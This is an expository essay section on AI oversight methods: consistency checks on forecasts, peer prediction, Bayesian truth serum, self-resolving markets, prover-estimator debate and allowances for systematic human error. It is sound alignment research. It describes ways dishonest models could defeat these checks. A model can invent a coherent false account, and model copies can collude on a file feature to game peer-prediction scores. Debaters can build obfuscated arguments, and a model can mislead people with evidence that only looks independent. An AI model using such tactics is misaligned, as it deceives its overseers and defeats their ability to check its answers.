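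Forecasts can also conflict over time. Suppose a model gives the flood a 30 percent chance today but expects its forecast to be 40 percent, on average, after it reads next year's river survey. A bettor can exploit that difference too. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if the two forecasts differ by D, the bettor can guarantee a profit of at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's wealth, or about 9 percent here. This check is useful for distant events because the overseer can watch the forecast change long before the event is due.

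### Coherent and wrong

Passing all of these tests doesn't make a forecast accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent, yet no bettor can construct a Dutch book against this forecaster, however many questions the bettor asks. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including negation and expected evidence.

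Consistency is also a risky training target. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent with the rules used in the adjustment, but neither their consistency with other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a method that examines the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts, not just the numbers, improved both consistency and accuracy. Presumably this works because a contradiction in the reasoning can reveal which forecast rests on a mistake.

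Checking answers for consistency helps with honest mistakes. A dishonest model could invent a complete but false account of the two drugs and answer every question from it. Its answers would all fit together, so no consistency check would catch the model.

### Scoring people against each other

Another approach compares different people's answers. Suppose many doctors read the dead patient's file, and each forms a yes-or-no impression of whether she would have survived on the other drug. They all accept that 10 percent of such patients would have survived, and that each doctor's impression has an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others'. Game theorists call these shared assumptions a common prior.

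Paying the doctors to agree with each other would not work. Suppose one doctor, Nina, has the impression "yes". Because survival is rare, she still puts the chance that the patient would have survived at 31 percent, and the chance that another doctor has the impression "yes" at 38 percent. She is therefore more likely to match a colleague if she answers "no", against her own impression.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, fixes this by using Nina's answer to forecast her colleague's. If she answers "yes", the organiser forecasts a 38 percent chance that her colleague will answer "yes". If she answers "no", the organiser forecasts 22 percent, which is what a doctor with the impression "no" would believe. Once the colleague has answered, the organiser scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Nina believes 38 percent, so an honest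 "yes" gives her the best expected score.

The theorem is that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is. It requires that the participants have a common prior, that the organiser knows this prior, and that each impression leads to a different forecast.

Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is answering "no" without opening the file. If all of Nina's colleagues do that, she does best by doing it too. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the doctors would then average about 0.05, compared with 0.19 if they were all honest.

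### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, works even if the organiser doesn't know the prior. Each participant gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A participant who gives answer k gets the score

log(x_k / y_k) + α · Σ_j x_j · log(z_j / x_j),

where x_j is the share of the group that gives answer j, y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and z_j is the participant's own prediction. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and the positive number α sets its weight. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

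In a very large group of honest doctors, 80 percent answer "yes" if the patient would have survived, and 20 percent answer "yes" if she would not. Doctors whose impression is "yes" predict that 38 percent will answer "yes", and the others predict 22 percent. If 80 percent answer "yes", the geometric mean of their predictions is 34 percent, so each "yes" earns log(80/34), or about 0.85. If only 20 percent do, the mean is 24 percent and each "yes" loses about 0.19. Nina gives the first case a 31 percent chance, so answering "yes" earns her 0.13 on average. Answering "no" would lose her 0.31 on average, even though she expects most doctors to answer "no".

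Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium if the group is large enough, the participants share a prior, and people draw the same conclusions about the group exactly when they have the same impression. No other equilibrium gives a higher average for the first part of the score. If everyone answers "no" and predicts that everyone else will, they all score 0. However, when α is 1, the group's scores always add up to 0, so an honest group's total is no higher than that of a group that never opened the file. Honesty raises the total only if α is below 1. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no" and score as much as they would by being honest.

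The theorem is about whether the doctors report their impressions honestly, and those impressions may be wrong. If they all learned from a textbook that exaggerated the benefits of the second drug, "yes" could be surprisingly common and still false. The common prior is also a strong assumption for the questions people disagree about most. Two doctors trained in rival traditions may start by assuming different survival rates, and then the same answer means something different from each.

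Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. They prove that, with a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. If priors differ but come from the same population, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts.

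In one test, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Retraining it on peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. This method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

The questions in these tests had correct answers, which Qiu and colleagues left out of the scoring and used only to measure accuracy. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that priors differ less in science and mathematics, which would make the method weakest in fields with few answer keys. The method also relies on most participants being honest. In one experiment with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once there were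 two of them, although a smaller expert did better.

### Markets that settle themselves

Nina answers only "yes" or "no", while a prediction market collects probabilities and combines them as they come in. An ordinary market pays out once the outcome is known. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) settle the market using the last participant's forecast instead of the outcome. Their market is meant for questions such as the effect of a policy that a government has already adopted.

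1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k participants get a flat fee.
4. Everyone else gets r · log(q/q′) + (1 − r) · log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)), where q is their own forecast, q′ is the one just before it, and r is the last one.

For example, if Nina raises the forecast from 50 to 70 percent and the last participant says 80, she earns 0.17. If the last participant says 40, she loses 0.17.

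The flat fee is meant to keep participants from misleading whoever comes next. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a forecaster who believes the probability is 49 percent but could claim to have seen evidence for 99 percent. If the next participant is the last and has almost no information, they will believe the claim and also report about 99 percent. The liar's forecast then matches a confident final forecast, which scores far better than matching an uncertain one. If k more participants with independent information come in between, the effect of the lie mostly fades before the market ends.

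They prove that, for a large enough k, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and believe that earlier participants did too. The theorem assumes that participants are rational and risk-neutral, share a common prior, and each have at least a minimum amount of information. It also assumes that each participant's information is independent of the others' given the true answer. Apart from the minimum information requirement, these assumptions are standard for ordinary prediction markets.

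Here too, everyone repeating the same uninformative forecast is an equilibrium. But participants earn only by improving on the forecast before theirs. If they all repeat the same one, then among those whose pay depends on the final forecast, everyone after the first earns nothing. Unlike simple peer prediction, this gives the group a reason to prefer honesty. However, in a variant that compares each forecast with one made an even number of steps later, participants can collect unlimited payoffs by alternating between 0 and 100 percent.

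There is little evidence on how self-resolving markets work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid out according to the final prices, which turned out to be right for 75 percent of the studies. The review doesn't count this as support for self-resolving markets, because the traders expected real outcomes to settle their bets. It compares a market without such outcomes to a bubble, in which traders care only about what other traders will pay.

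### A panel of near-identical models

An overseer could fill such a panel with AI models, which are cheap and can read every file, but models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. As with human raters who share mistakes, adding more forecasters soon stops helping. If their errors are equally large, averaging removes at most 23 percent of the error variance at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 80 percent at 0.2.

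Newer models may be worse in this respect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more similar errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture.

Using copies of one model breaks the independence assumption in the market theorem. With ten copies, the last may have no information that the first lacked, so its forecast is a poor substitute for the outcome. If the copies share a mistake, the final forecast repeats it, and the market rewards them for it.

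Copies can also coordinate without communicating. If two copies answer "yes" whenever the patient's file has an odd number of pages, each answer predicts the other perfectly. When half the files have an odd number of pages and the expert hasn't noticed the trick, each copy scores log 2, or about 0.69 per file, under Qiu and colleagues' scoring rule. Two honest doctors with the impressions described above would score about 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover this trick because, in its model, a participant can only report its own answer or a disguised version of it. But training that rewards a high score could teach models such a trick without anyone intending it. Using models from different developers would make this coordination harder, though they could still use any feature of the file that all of them notice.

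## Can debate reach a sound verdict when every piece of evidence is uncertain?

Most conclusions rest on many uncertain claims. A conclusion about whether a drug works may depend on a dozen studies, any of which could contain a mistake, and an overseer has to reach one verdict despite that uncertainty. In the stochastic protocol described earlier, model A writes out the complete argument. For a large piece of software, A would have to document how and why every part works. A recursive debate, like the earlier one about counting primes, takes much less work. Alice splits her claim into parts, and the debate follows only the part that her opponent, Bob, disputes, until a person can judge what is left.

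The saving depends on Bob being able to pick the false part.

### How to hide a false claim

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent a sound verdict. In their tests, people debated and judged physics questions. The dishonest side could build what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

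Their method is simplest in formal logic. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim F. She picks a statement S that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "S" and "if S, then F". If S is true, the second claim is false. If S is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true by convention. So exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can only guess which. Alice then splits each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing which.

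The same thing can happen with prime numbers. Suppose N is the product of two primes with 300 digits each. A quick test shows that N is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice still claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers up to the square root of N into ten ranges that are, as far as anyone can tell, equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that none of them does. Nine of her ten claims are true, and Bob would have to factor N to pick out the false one reliably in every round.

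A judge might learn to distrust this argument, because searching ranges is an odd way to show that a number is prime. Barnes and Christiano found no such warning sign in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and a mistake in any of many steps could ruin them. They wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

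### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Bob an easier job. He is now an estimator and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that his numbers are wrong.

The overseer first sets the number of splits, d, and a number ρ (rho) that reflects how much the conclusion may depend on small doubts. The models play for points, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

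1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gains 1/ρ^(d+1) points if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
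4. A draw from Bob's probabilities marks every subclaim as true or false. The rule that connects the subclaims to the claim turns these marks into a result, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference times a weight. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the models repeat steps 2 to 4 with it until they have made d splits. The weight is 1/ρ^d for the first split and grows by a factor of ρ each time.
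6. A person judges the last subclaim, using facts supplied by a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. Alice again names a direction, and gains or loses the full difference between the judgement and Bob's probability.

When Alice claims that N is prime, Bob can put the probability at 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely. This is consistent with his probability of 0, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. It also gives each of her ten claims a probability of 90 percent. If she picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but loses 0.9 the other time. She therefore gains nothing on average, even though Bob never had to find the factor.

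Bob's numbers only have to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth, as in the outcome indistinguishability described in the discussion of forecasts. Bob must therefore know whatever Alice knows. If Alice had multiplied the two primes herself, she could pick a range she knew contained no factors and gain 0.1 every time. The theorem rules this out by letting Bob consult Alice's own functions. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the protocol to a forum of alignment researchers. When a reader there asked about this case, Irving replied that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones. He expects a stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

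### How far small doubts can carry

Bob may also be the dishonest one. Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of the studies favour it, and eight out of twelve do. Alice correctly answers yes, but Bob puts the probability at 0. He could support this by denying all eight favourable studies, but Alice would then pick one of them and the judge would expose him. A safer lie is to say that two of the eight are wrong and that he doesn't know which two. Only six studies would then favour the drug, which is not a majority. Bob's probability for each favourable study is 75 percent, so he is off by only 25 percentage points on any one study although he is completely wrong about the drug.

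Stability measures how far a liar can stretch small errors in this way. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every set of probabilities that Bob could state,

P[the conclusion comes out wrong] ≤ ρ · max P[subclaim i comes out wrong],

where the maximum runs over all the subclaims. In the drug example, an error of 25 points per study produces an error of 100 points in the conclusion, so ρ is 4. This is also the value that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for a drug that two thirds of the studies favour.

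The calculation works for any majority. If a share f of the studies is favourable, Bob has to cast doubt on enough of them to bring the share down to one half. He spreads this doubt evenly over the favourable studies, so each gets an error of (f − 1/2)/f, and the conclusion is then entirely wrong. Therefore

ρ = f/(f − 1/2).

This is exact for an even number of studies and nearly exact for a large odd number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a known measure of how easily changes to a yes-or-no function's inputs can flip its output.

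ρ has to match the argument, or Bob can gain by lying. Suppose the debate about the twelve studies has a single split and the overseer sets ρ to 4. If Bob is honest, Alice earns 1/16 in the first step. If he lies, he keeps that 1/16 from her but loses 1/4 when the judge confirms the study she picks. Now suppose 51 out of 100 studies favour the drug and ρ is still 4. Bob only has to claim that one of the 51 is wrong, so he is off by 1/51 on each. He still keeps 1/16 from Alice but loses only 1/51, about a third of that, so he gains by lying. Setting ρ to 51 prevents this but lowers Alice's reward for a correct answer to 1/2,601.

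The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities. Bob stated how likely each subclaim was, given the results of the draw for earlier subclaims. This broke the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it by using marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim on its own. The ten ranges illustrate how conditional probabilities can hurt an honest Bob. Sometimes the draw marks the first nine ranges as free of factors. Bob knows there is a factor somewhere, so his conditional probability that the tenth range is free of factors has to be 0. Alice picks the tenth range and says his number is too low, and she is right nine times in ten. Bob loses because of a random draw that carried no information about N. His marginal probability for the tenth range would have stayed at 90 percent.

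### What the theorem guarantees

Let V be Alice's total points, A(x) her answer to question x, and L(x) the correct answer. Theorem 6.1 has two parts.

For completeness, suppose there is an argument that is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ of questions. Suppose also that, on all but a fraction γ, Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Then she has an honest strategy that, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, earns

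E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

Soundness says that for every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average over all questions down to

E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

An Alice who always answers correctly can therefore earn about 1/ρ^(d+1), while one who always answers wrongly can earn at most η. Bob's strategy fits in a circuit of size on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the question's length and each step of the circuit may consult Alice.

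A second theorem covers the case where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best reply, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. If each condition for completeness fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly. With ε at 1 percent, that is more than 95 percent.

The factor 2^(3q) appears because Bob has to weigh every combination of true and false subclaims. With twelve subclaims it is about 69 billion, so a claim can be split into only a few subclaims at a time. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth, and each correction uses the correct answers. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this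 construction as an exponential-time algorithm and suggests that any general method would probably need exponential time too.

Training might find a good Bob anyway. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. They used larger models from OpenAI and Google in place of a human judge. They trained Bob directly on the accuracy of his probabilities, but with the smallest model his accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and Alice's reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed close to one half.

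Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. The debates were shallow, and nobody tried to hide a flaw in them. Models this small also struggle to split a claim sensibly, so the result is weak evidence about what current frontier models could learn. But they argue that the problem goes beyond scale, because training may be unable to reach an equilibrium even if it rewards honesty.

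### The price of a close call

The table below shows how the honest Alice's guaranteed reward depends on the size of the majority with three splits. The last column gives ρ³, and training needs on the order of ρ³ debates before it gets a useful signal.

| Share of studies in favour | Error per study that reverses the conclusion | ρ | Guaranteed reward | Debates needed (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
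| 100% | 50 points | 2 | 1/16 | 8 |
| 90% | 44 points | 2.25 | about 1/26 | 11 |
| two thirds | 25 points | 4 | 1/256 | 64 |
| 60% | 17 points | 6 | 1/1,296 | 216 |
| 55% | 9 points | 11 | 1/14,641 | 1,331 |
| 51% | 2 points | 51 | about 1 in 6.8 million | 133,000 |

Bob also has to be more precise. He can tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one only if he keeps η well below the reward for honesty, and his size grows with 1/η². Going from two thirds to 51 percent multiplies the bound on his size by about 700 million, even if the number of subclaims stays the same.

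In the protocol with random human answers, close questions also required more work, which grew with the square of the Lipschitz constant K. Here, close evidence reduces the reward, and the reductions multiply with every split. The table assumes that the evidence is equally close at each of the three levels, since the theorem uses one ρ for the whole argument. The proof seems to work equally well with a separate ρ for each split. In that case, one 51 percent majority that rests on two levels of two-thirds majorities would reduce the reward to about 1 in 3,300. At an exact tie, however, there is no majority to defend and ρ has no finite value.

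As with the Lipschitz condition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable because conclusions this delicate are unreliable anyway. Scientific reviewers often apply a similar test, dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. This makes sense for the drug, since one flawed study among 51 would not be surprising, but less sense if the 100 items are votes. If 51 out of 100 people think that the father should not read his daughter's diary, the majority is narrow but may be certain, because anyone can recount the votes. The protocol requires the same amount of work in both cases.

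Arguments in which every step is necessary require many debates too. If a proof has ten such steps, Bob can say that one of them is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He is off by 10 points on each step and by 100 on the proof, so ρ is 10. Three rounds of splitting each claim into ten produce 1,000 final claims, and training needs on the order of 1,000 debates. The protocol therefore saves no work over checking final claims at random, which would take about 1,000 checks to find a single flaw.

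Elizabeth Barnes raised this objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post. She wrote that the original problem was to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look just like them. A protocol that gives up on both kinds avoids being fooled but leaves that problem unsolved, and she said it doesn't handle the examples in *Debate update*. She hopes, among other things, for a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would have noticed a flaw. Irving agreed and wants experiments to find out how often the problem comes up in practice.

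### When a true claim has no stable argument

The theorem needs stability only for completeness. If a true claim has no stable argument, a lying Bob can take away much of Alice's reward for telling the truth, as he did with the 51 studies, so training may not teach her to defend the claim. The limit on her reward for false claims still holds, however unstable or obfuscated her arguments are.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on this asymmetry. They outline how a developer could argue that an AI research assistant trained with this protocol is safe. On questions without stable arguments, they write, the protocol returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. They leave the evidence for stability blank in their sketch because they are not yet sure how to support that claim.

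The protocol as written has no such output, because Alice must always answer yes or no. An overseer can observe her average reward. If it falls well short of 1/ρ^(d+1), something has gone wrong, but because the average covers many questions, it doesn't show which answers to discard. A high average is also reassuring only if Bob is playing close to his best.

Whether it is safe to reject a true claim depends on the claim. Suppose 51 out of 100 studies find that a drug damages the liver. If Alice cannot defend the claim that the drug is harmful, and the overseer takes her failure as evidence that it is harmless, patients may be hurt. To avoid this, the overseer would have to treat the question as unanswered.

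### What if there is no correct answer?

Both parts of the theorem assume that the question and all its subclaims have correct answers. Bob's probabilities express what he doesn't know, and an honest Alice is supposed to know whether each subclaim is true. The protocol therefore handles uncertain evidence about a definite fact, such as whether the drug works, but it wasn't designed for claims that have no definite answer.

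Suppose the claim is that snails count as pets, and 55 percent of judges would say yes. If a judge picked at random makes the final decision, Bob does best to state 55 percent, because Alice could gain from any other number. Alice then does best to answer yes, since the draw in the first step is more likely to match that answer. The debate might therefore end with the majority view and no mention of the other 45 percent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee even that, because the soundness bound contains L(x), which may not exist for this question. AISI says that for problems without a perfect answer, "the debate could output anything".

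Buhl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting their argument to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. This restriction may be hard to apply, because AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step, such as spelling out what the question means before considering any evidence. Alice might have five good reasons for her answer about the snails that all depend on how she reads the word "pet". AISI adds that the theorems treat such steps as known to both models, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

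### Proving honesty instead of correctness

AISI's proposed remedy is a weaker guarantee. A model can be honest and still wrong, so a protocol might be able to guarantee that a debate returns the model's "genuine best guess" even when it cannot guarantee the right answer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that this weaker goal might make stability unnecessary. In their own argument, though, they define honesty as outputting correct answers, so the word has two meanings in closely related work.

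AISI's initial guess at a definition is that the model is honest if no small program can tell correct runs of the judging procedure M from incorrect ones better than chance by more than an amount of order ε. These programs may consult anything the debaters can compute.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 contracts by whether they give a termination date, and gets 200 wrong. A small program has to pick out the wrong answers, and it may query the same model further, such as on whether clause 40 contains a date. If any such program succeeds, the model had the information to do better and didn't use it. If every such program fails, the 200 errors are honest mistakes.

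Taken literally, the definition seems to count an honest model as dishonest if it is surer of some answers than of others. The program could ask the model how confident it is and guess that the least confident answers are wrong, which would beat chance. Comparing the errors with the model's stated confidence might fix this, much as outcome indistinguishability compares real outcomes with forecasts. AISI has no theorem showing that any protocol produces honesty in this sense, and it lists as an open question whether the definition would reduce the need for stability or computing power.

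The definition also still refers to correct and incorrect runs. "Best guess" has a clear meaning when a question is merely hard, but the question about the snails may have no answer. An honest model would say so, but its reply can't be classified as correct or incorrect without an answer to compare it with.

### Evidence that only looks independent

A stable argument can lead to a false conclusion even about a definite fact. Suppose eight out of twelve studies favour the drug, but six of the eight used the same faulty patient records. Each claim of the form "this study found an improvement" is true, and a judge would confirm any of them. The argument has a ρ of 4, and the debate reaches the correct verdict that most studies favour the drug. Bob has no false subclaim to doubt unless the argument includes a claim that the studies are independent.

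Further evidence from the same source adds little, just as additional raters or forecasting models add little when they share mistakes. AISI worries that an AI system could make people overconfident by giving them many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from the same source.

The first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper relied on independence to make arguments stable. It replaced each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, and each piece had to be very likely to be right, whatever the others showed. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that getting stability by voting makes safety depend on the overseer knowing that the evidence is independent, which the protocol cannot check. Stability alone is needed only for usefulness.

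Under the corrected definition, voting doesn't seem to help with arguments in which every step is necessary. Suppose each step of the ten-step proof has its own large set of evidence. Bob can claim that one step and half of its evidence are wrong, without saying which step or which half. He is then off by only 5 points on each piece of evidence, so ρ rises from 10 to 20. The definition allows for any pattern of errors Bob might claim, including ones that would be very unlikely if the evidence were independent.

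Someone therefore has to judge whether pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could do this accurately, and leave the question open. AISI suggests that debate itself might settle such questions, and expects the right notion of independence to differ between empirical evidence and abstract argument. In the forum discussion, AISI researcher Jacob Pfau gave an example that falls between the two. Debaters who can see a textbook's proof argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof. They have to appeal to what would make a proof natural or clear, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

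It is even less clear for values. Someone might argue that the father should leave the diary alone because his daughter needs a place to think without an audience, and also because she is entitled to keep secrets. A debate that counts these as two separate reasons may be counting one value twice, since people who put privacy first will probably accept both and people who put safety first may be moved by neither.

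## What can be guaranteed against systematic human error if no answer key reveals it?

Asking more people averages out random slips, but not mistakes they share. If 80 of every 100 lawyers misread any clause with a double negative, a majority of 101 lawyers will almost certainly misread such a clause.

Debaters can exploit systematic human errors but not random ones. Nobody can predict which lawyer will misread which clause by chance, but a model trained to win may learn that it wins when a dispute depends on a double negative. The stochastic protocol doesn't protect against this, because if 80 percent of lawyers would misread the clause and say yes, model A has to report 80 percent.

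An answer key, a record of correct answers that is independent of the judges, would reveal the pattern of errors. The overseer could then train the lawyers or have someone rewrite the double negatives. Without a key, the overseer can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

### An allowance for errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks what a protocol could still guarantee. He models the human as a function H that gives a probability distribution over the possible answers to each question in a set X. Debate theorems assume that the judging procedure M would give a safe answer if run in full with H. M can handle noise by asking the same question many times, but to handle systematic error it has to reach its conclusion through other questions that people get right. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement for M.

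He therefore starts from a weaker procedure, which would be safe if people made no errors or only random ones, and adds an assumption about how many errors they make:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

Nobody needs to know which questions these are. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley calls for a much richer theory of human error. He writes that tiredness and haste mostly cause random mistakes, while manipulation can cause predictable ones.

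To use the assumption, Irving changes the rules of debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions under μ. Whenever a person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds despite errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

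For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 200 studies favour it. A person judges each study, μ gives every study equal weight, and ε is 5 percent, so Bob may overrule ten judgements. Alice therefore needs people to find that at least 111 studies favour the drug. If they find 120, Bob can reduce the count to 110 and she still wins, but if they find 108, he can reduce it to 98 and she loses.

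If people are wrong about at most ten studies, Bob can mark exactly those studies and put in the right answers. An argument that holds whatever Bob does must also hold in this case, so its conclusion follows from the right answers too. However, as under ρ-stability, Alice loses some true claims when the result is close. If people judge every study correctly and 108 favour the drug, for example, she is right but cannot win.

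Bob's rule has to cover every question anyone might ask, so he cannot write it down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The overseer asks Cliff whether Bob has marked a question, and resets Cliff to the saved state after each reply. The overseer can also draw questions from μ and count how many Cliff marks, which requires no human answers.

Cliff must work out in advance which questions will matter, and this could be very hard. Irving would like to build Cliff's rule gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how, because different branches of a debate can lead to the same question. He is also unsure what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, so he may be unable to mark the ones people get wrong.

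### Ordinary questions and the debaters' questions

The assumption depends on μ, the distribution of questions. Irving considers using either the questions that people normally receive or those that trained debaters end up asking them.

People's accuracy on ordinary questions may be very different from their accuracy on the questions debaters steer them to. Suppose lawyers misread every double negative and nothing else, and 1 percent of the clauses in ordinary contracts contain one. The lawyers then read 99 percent of ordinary clauses correctly. But if trained debaters steer 90 percent of their disputes to double negatives, the lawyers are wrong in 90 percent of disputes. Irving concludes that accuracy on ordinary questions does not by itself make a debate safe. Zhang and colleagues face a similar problem with a single model whose answers influence what the person asks next. They require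 their limit on the person's errors to hold after every possible dialogue.

Bob's power to overrule can solve this problem if its limit is a share of all clauses, including ordinary ones. With ε at 1 percent, he can mark every double negative. But he could instead mark every clause of the contract under discussion, since one contract is a tiny part of all the clauses that lawyers read. The protocol would then be safe but useless, because Alice couldn't defend any claim that depends on a lawyer's judgement of that contract.

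If the debaters' own questions set the limit, Bob can overrule only a small part of the debate. The assumption about people is then much harder to believe, because training may lead the debaters to questions that people get wrong. An overseer can at least learn the debaters' questions by watching them after training, whereas the ordinary distribution of questions may be unknown. But the debaters' questions change as training continues, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

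### Wei Dai's objection

Irving wants an assumption about people that experiments can verify. The cryptographer Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asks how an experiment could verify ε. Many of the questions an overseer would want to ask have no known true answers to compare with the human ones.

Dai also doubts that many arguments would survive Bob's overruling, and offers an analogy. A halting oracle is an imaginary black box that reports whether any given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose it replaces the human in a debate about whether one particular program stops. Alice cannot work this out herself, so she relies on the oracle. Bob can overrule every answer that bears on this program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, for instance, and 1 percent of them is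 still about 10²⁸. The analogy assumes that Bob sees the question before he chooses his rule, as he does in the version with Cliff.

In his reply, Irving suggests two ways to set ε but does not take up the analogy. The problem seems serious to me only when μ covers far more questions than the debate needs. In the drug example, μ covered only the 200 studies, so Bob could overrule 5 percent of them, or ten. If μ covered 10,000 questions that doctors ordinarily answer, he could overrule 500, enough to include all 200 studies.

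Irving suggests comparing ordinary answers with more careful ones. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time will be more accurate than one person in a hurry. If the overseer also knows μ, which Irving says is hard, the comparison gives some idea of ε. Suppose a lawyer answers 1,000 questions at a minute each, a team spends a day on each, and they disagree on 20. If the team is always right, the lawyer's error rate is probably between 1 and 3 percent. But the comparison counts only the mistakes that time and expertise correct, so if the lawyer and the team both misread double negatives, it won't reveal those errors.

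Irving also suggests that the overseer raise ε until the debates stop making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing". It measures how much error the arguments can tolerate, which may have nothing to do with how much error people make. If the debates stop being useful at 5 percent and people are wrong 8 percent of the time, the overseer will settle on about 4 percent and have no guarantee, and nothing in the debates will show that the guarantee is missing.

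### When the better judge has different values

Careful judgement is a reasonable reference for contracts, where more time mostly means fewer mistakes, but a worse one for questions like whether a father may read his daughter's diary.

Suppose members of the public answer 1,000 questions about parents and children, and a panel of child psychologists then spends a week on each. The two groups disagree on 120. In 40 of these cases, the psychologists noticed something the public missed, for example that skipped lunches can signal an eating disorder. In the other 80, they care more about a child's privacy. An overseer who counted every disagreement as a public error would find 120 errors, although the panel could correct only 40. Adopting all of the panel's answers would correct those 40 but would also replace the public's values with the psychologists' in the other 80 cases.

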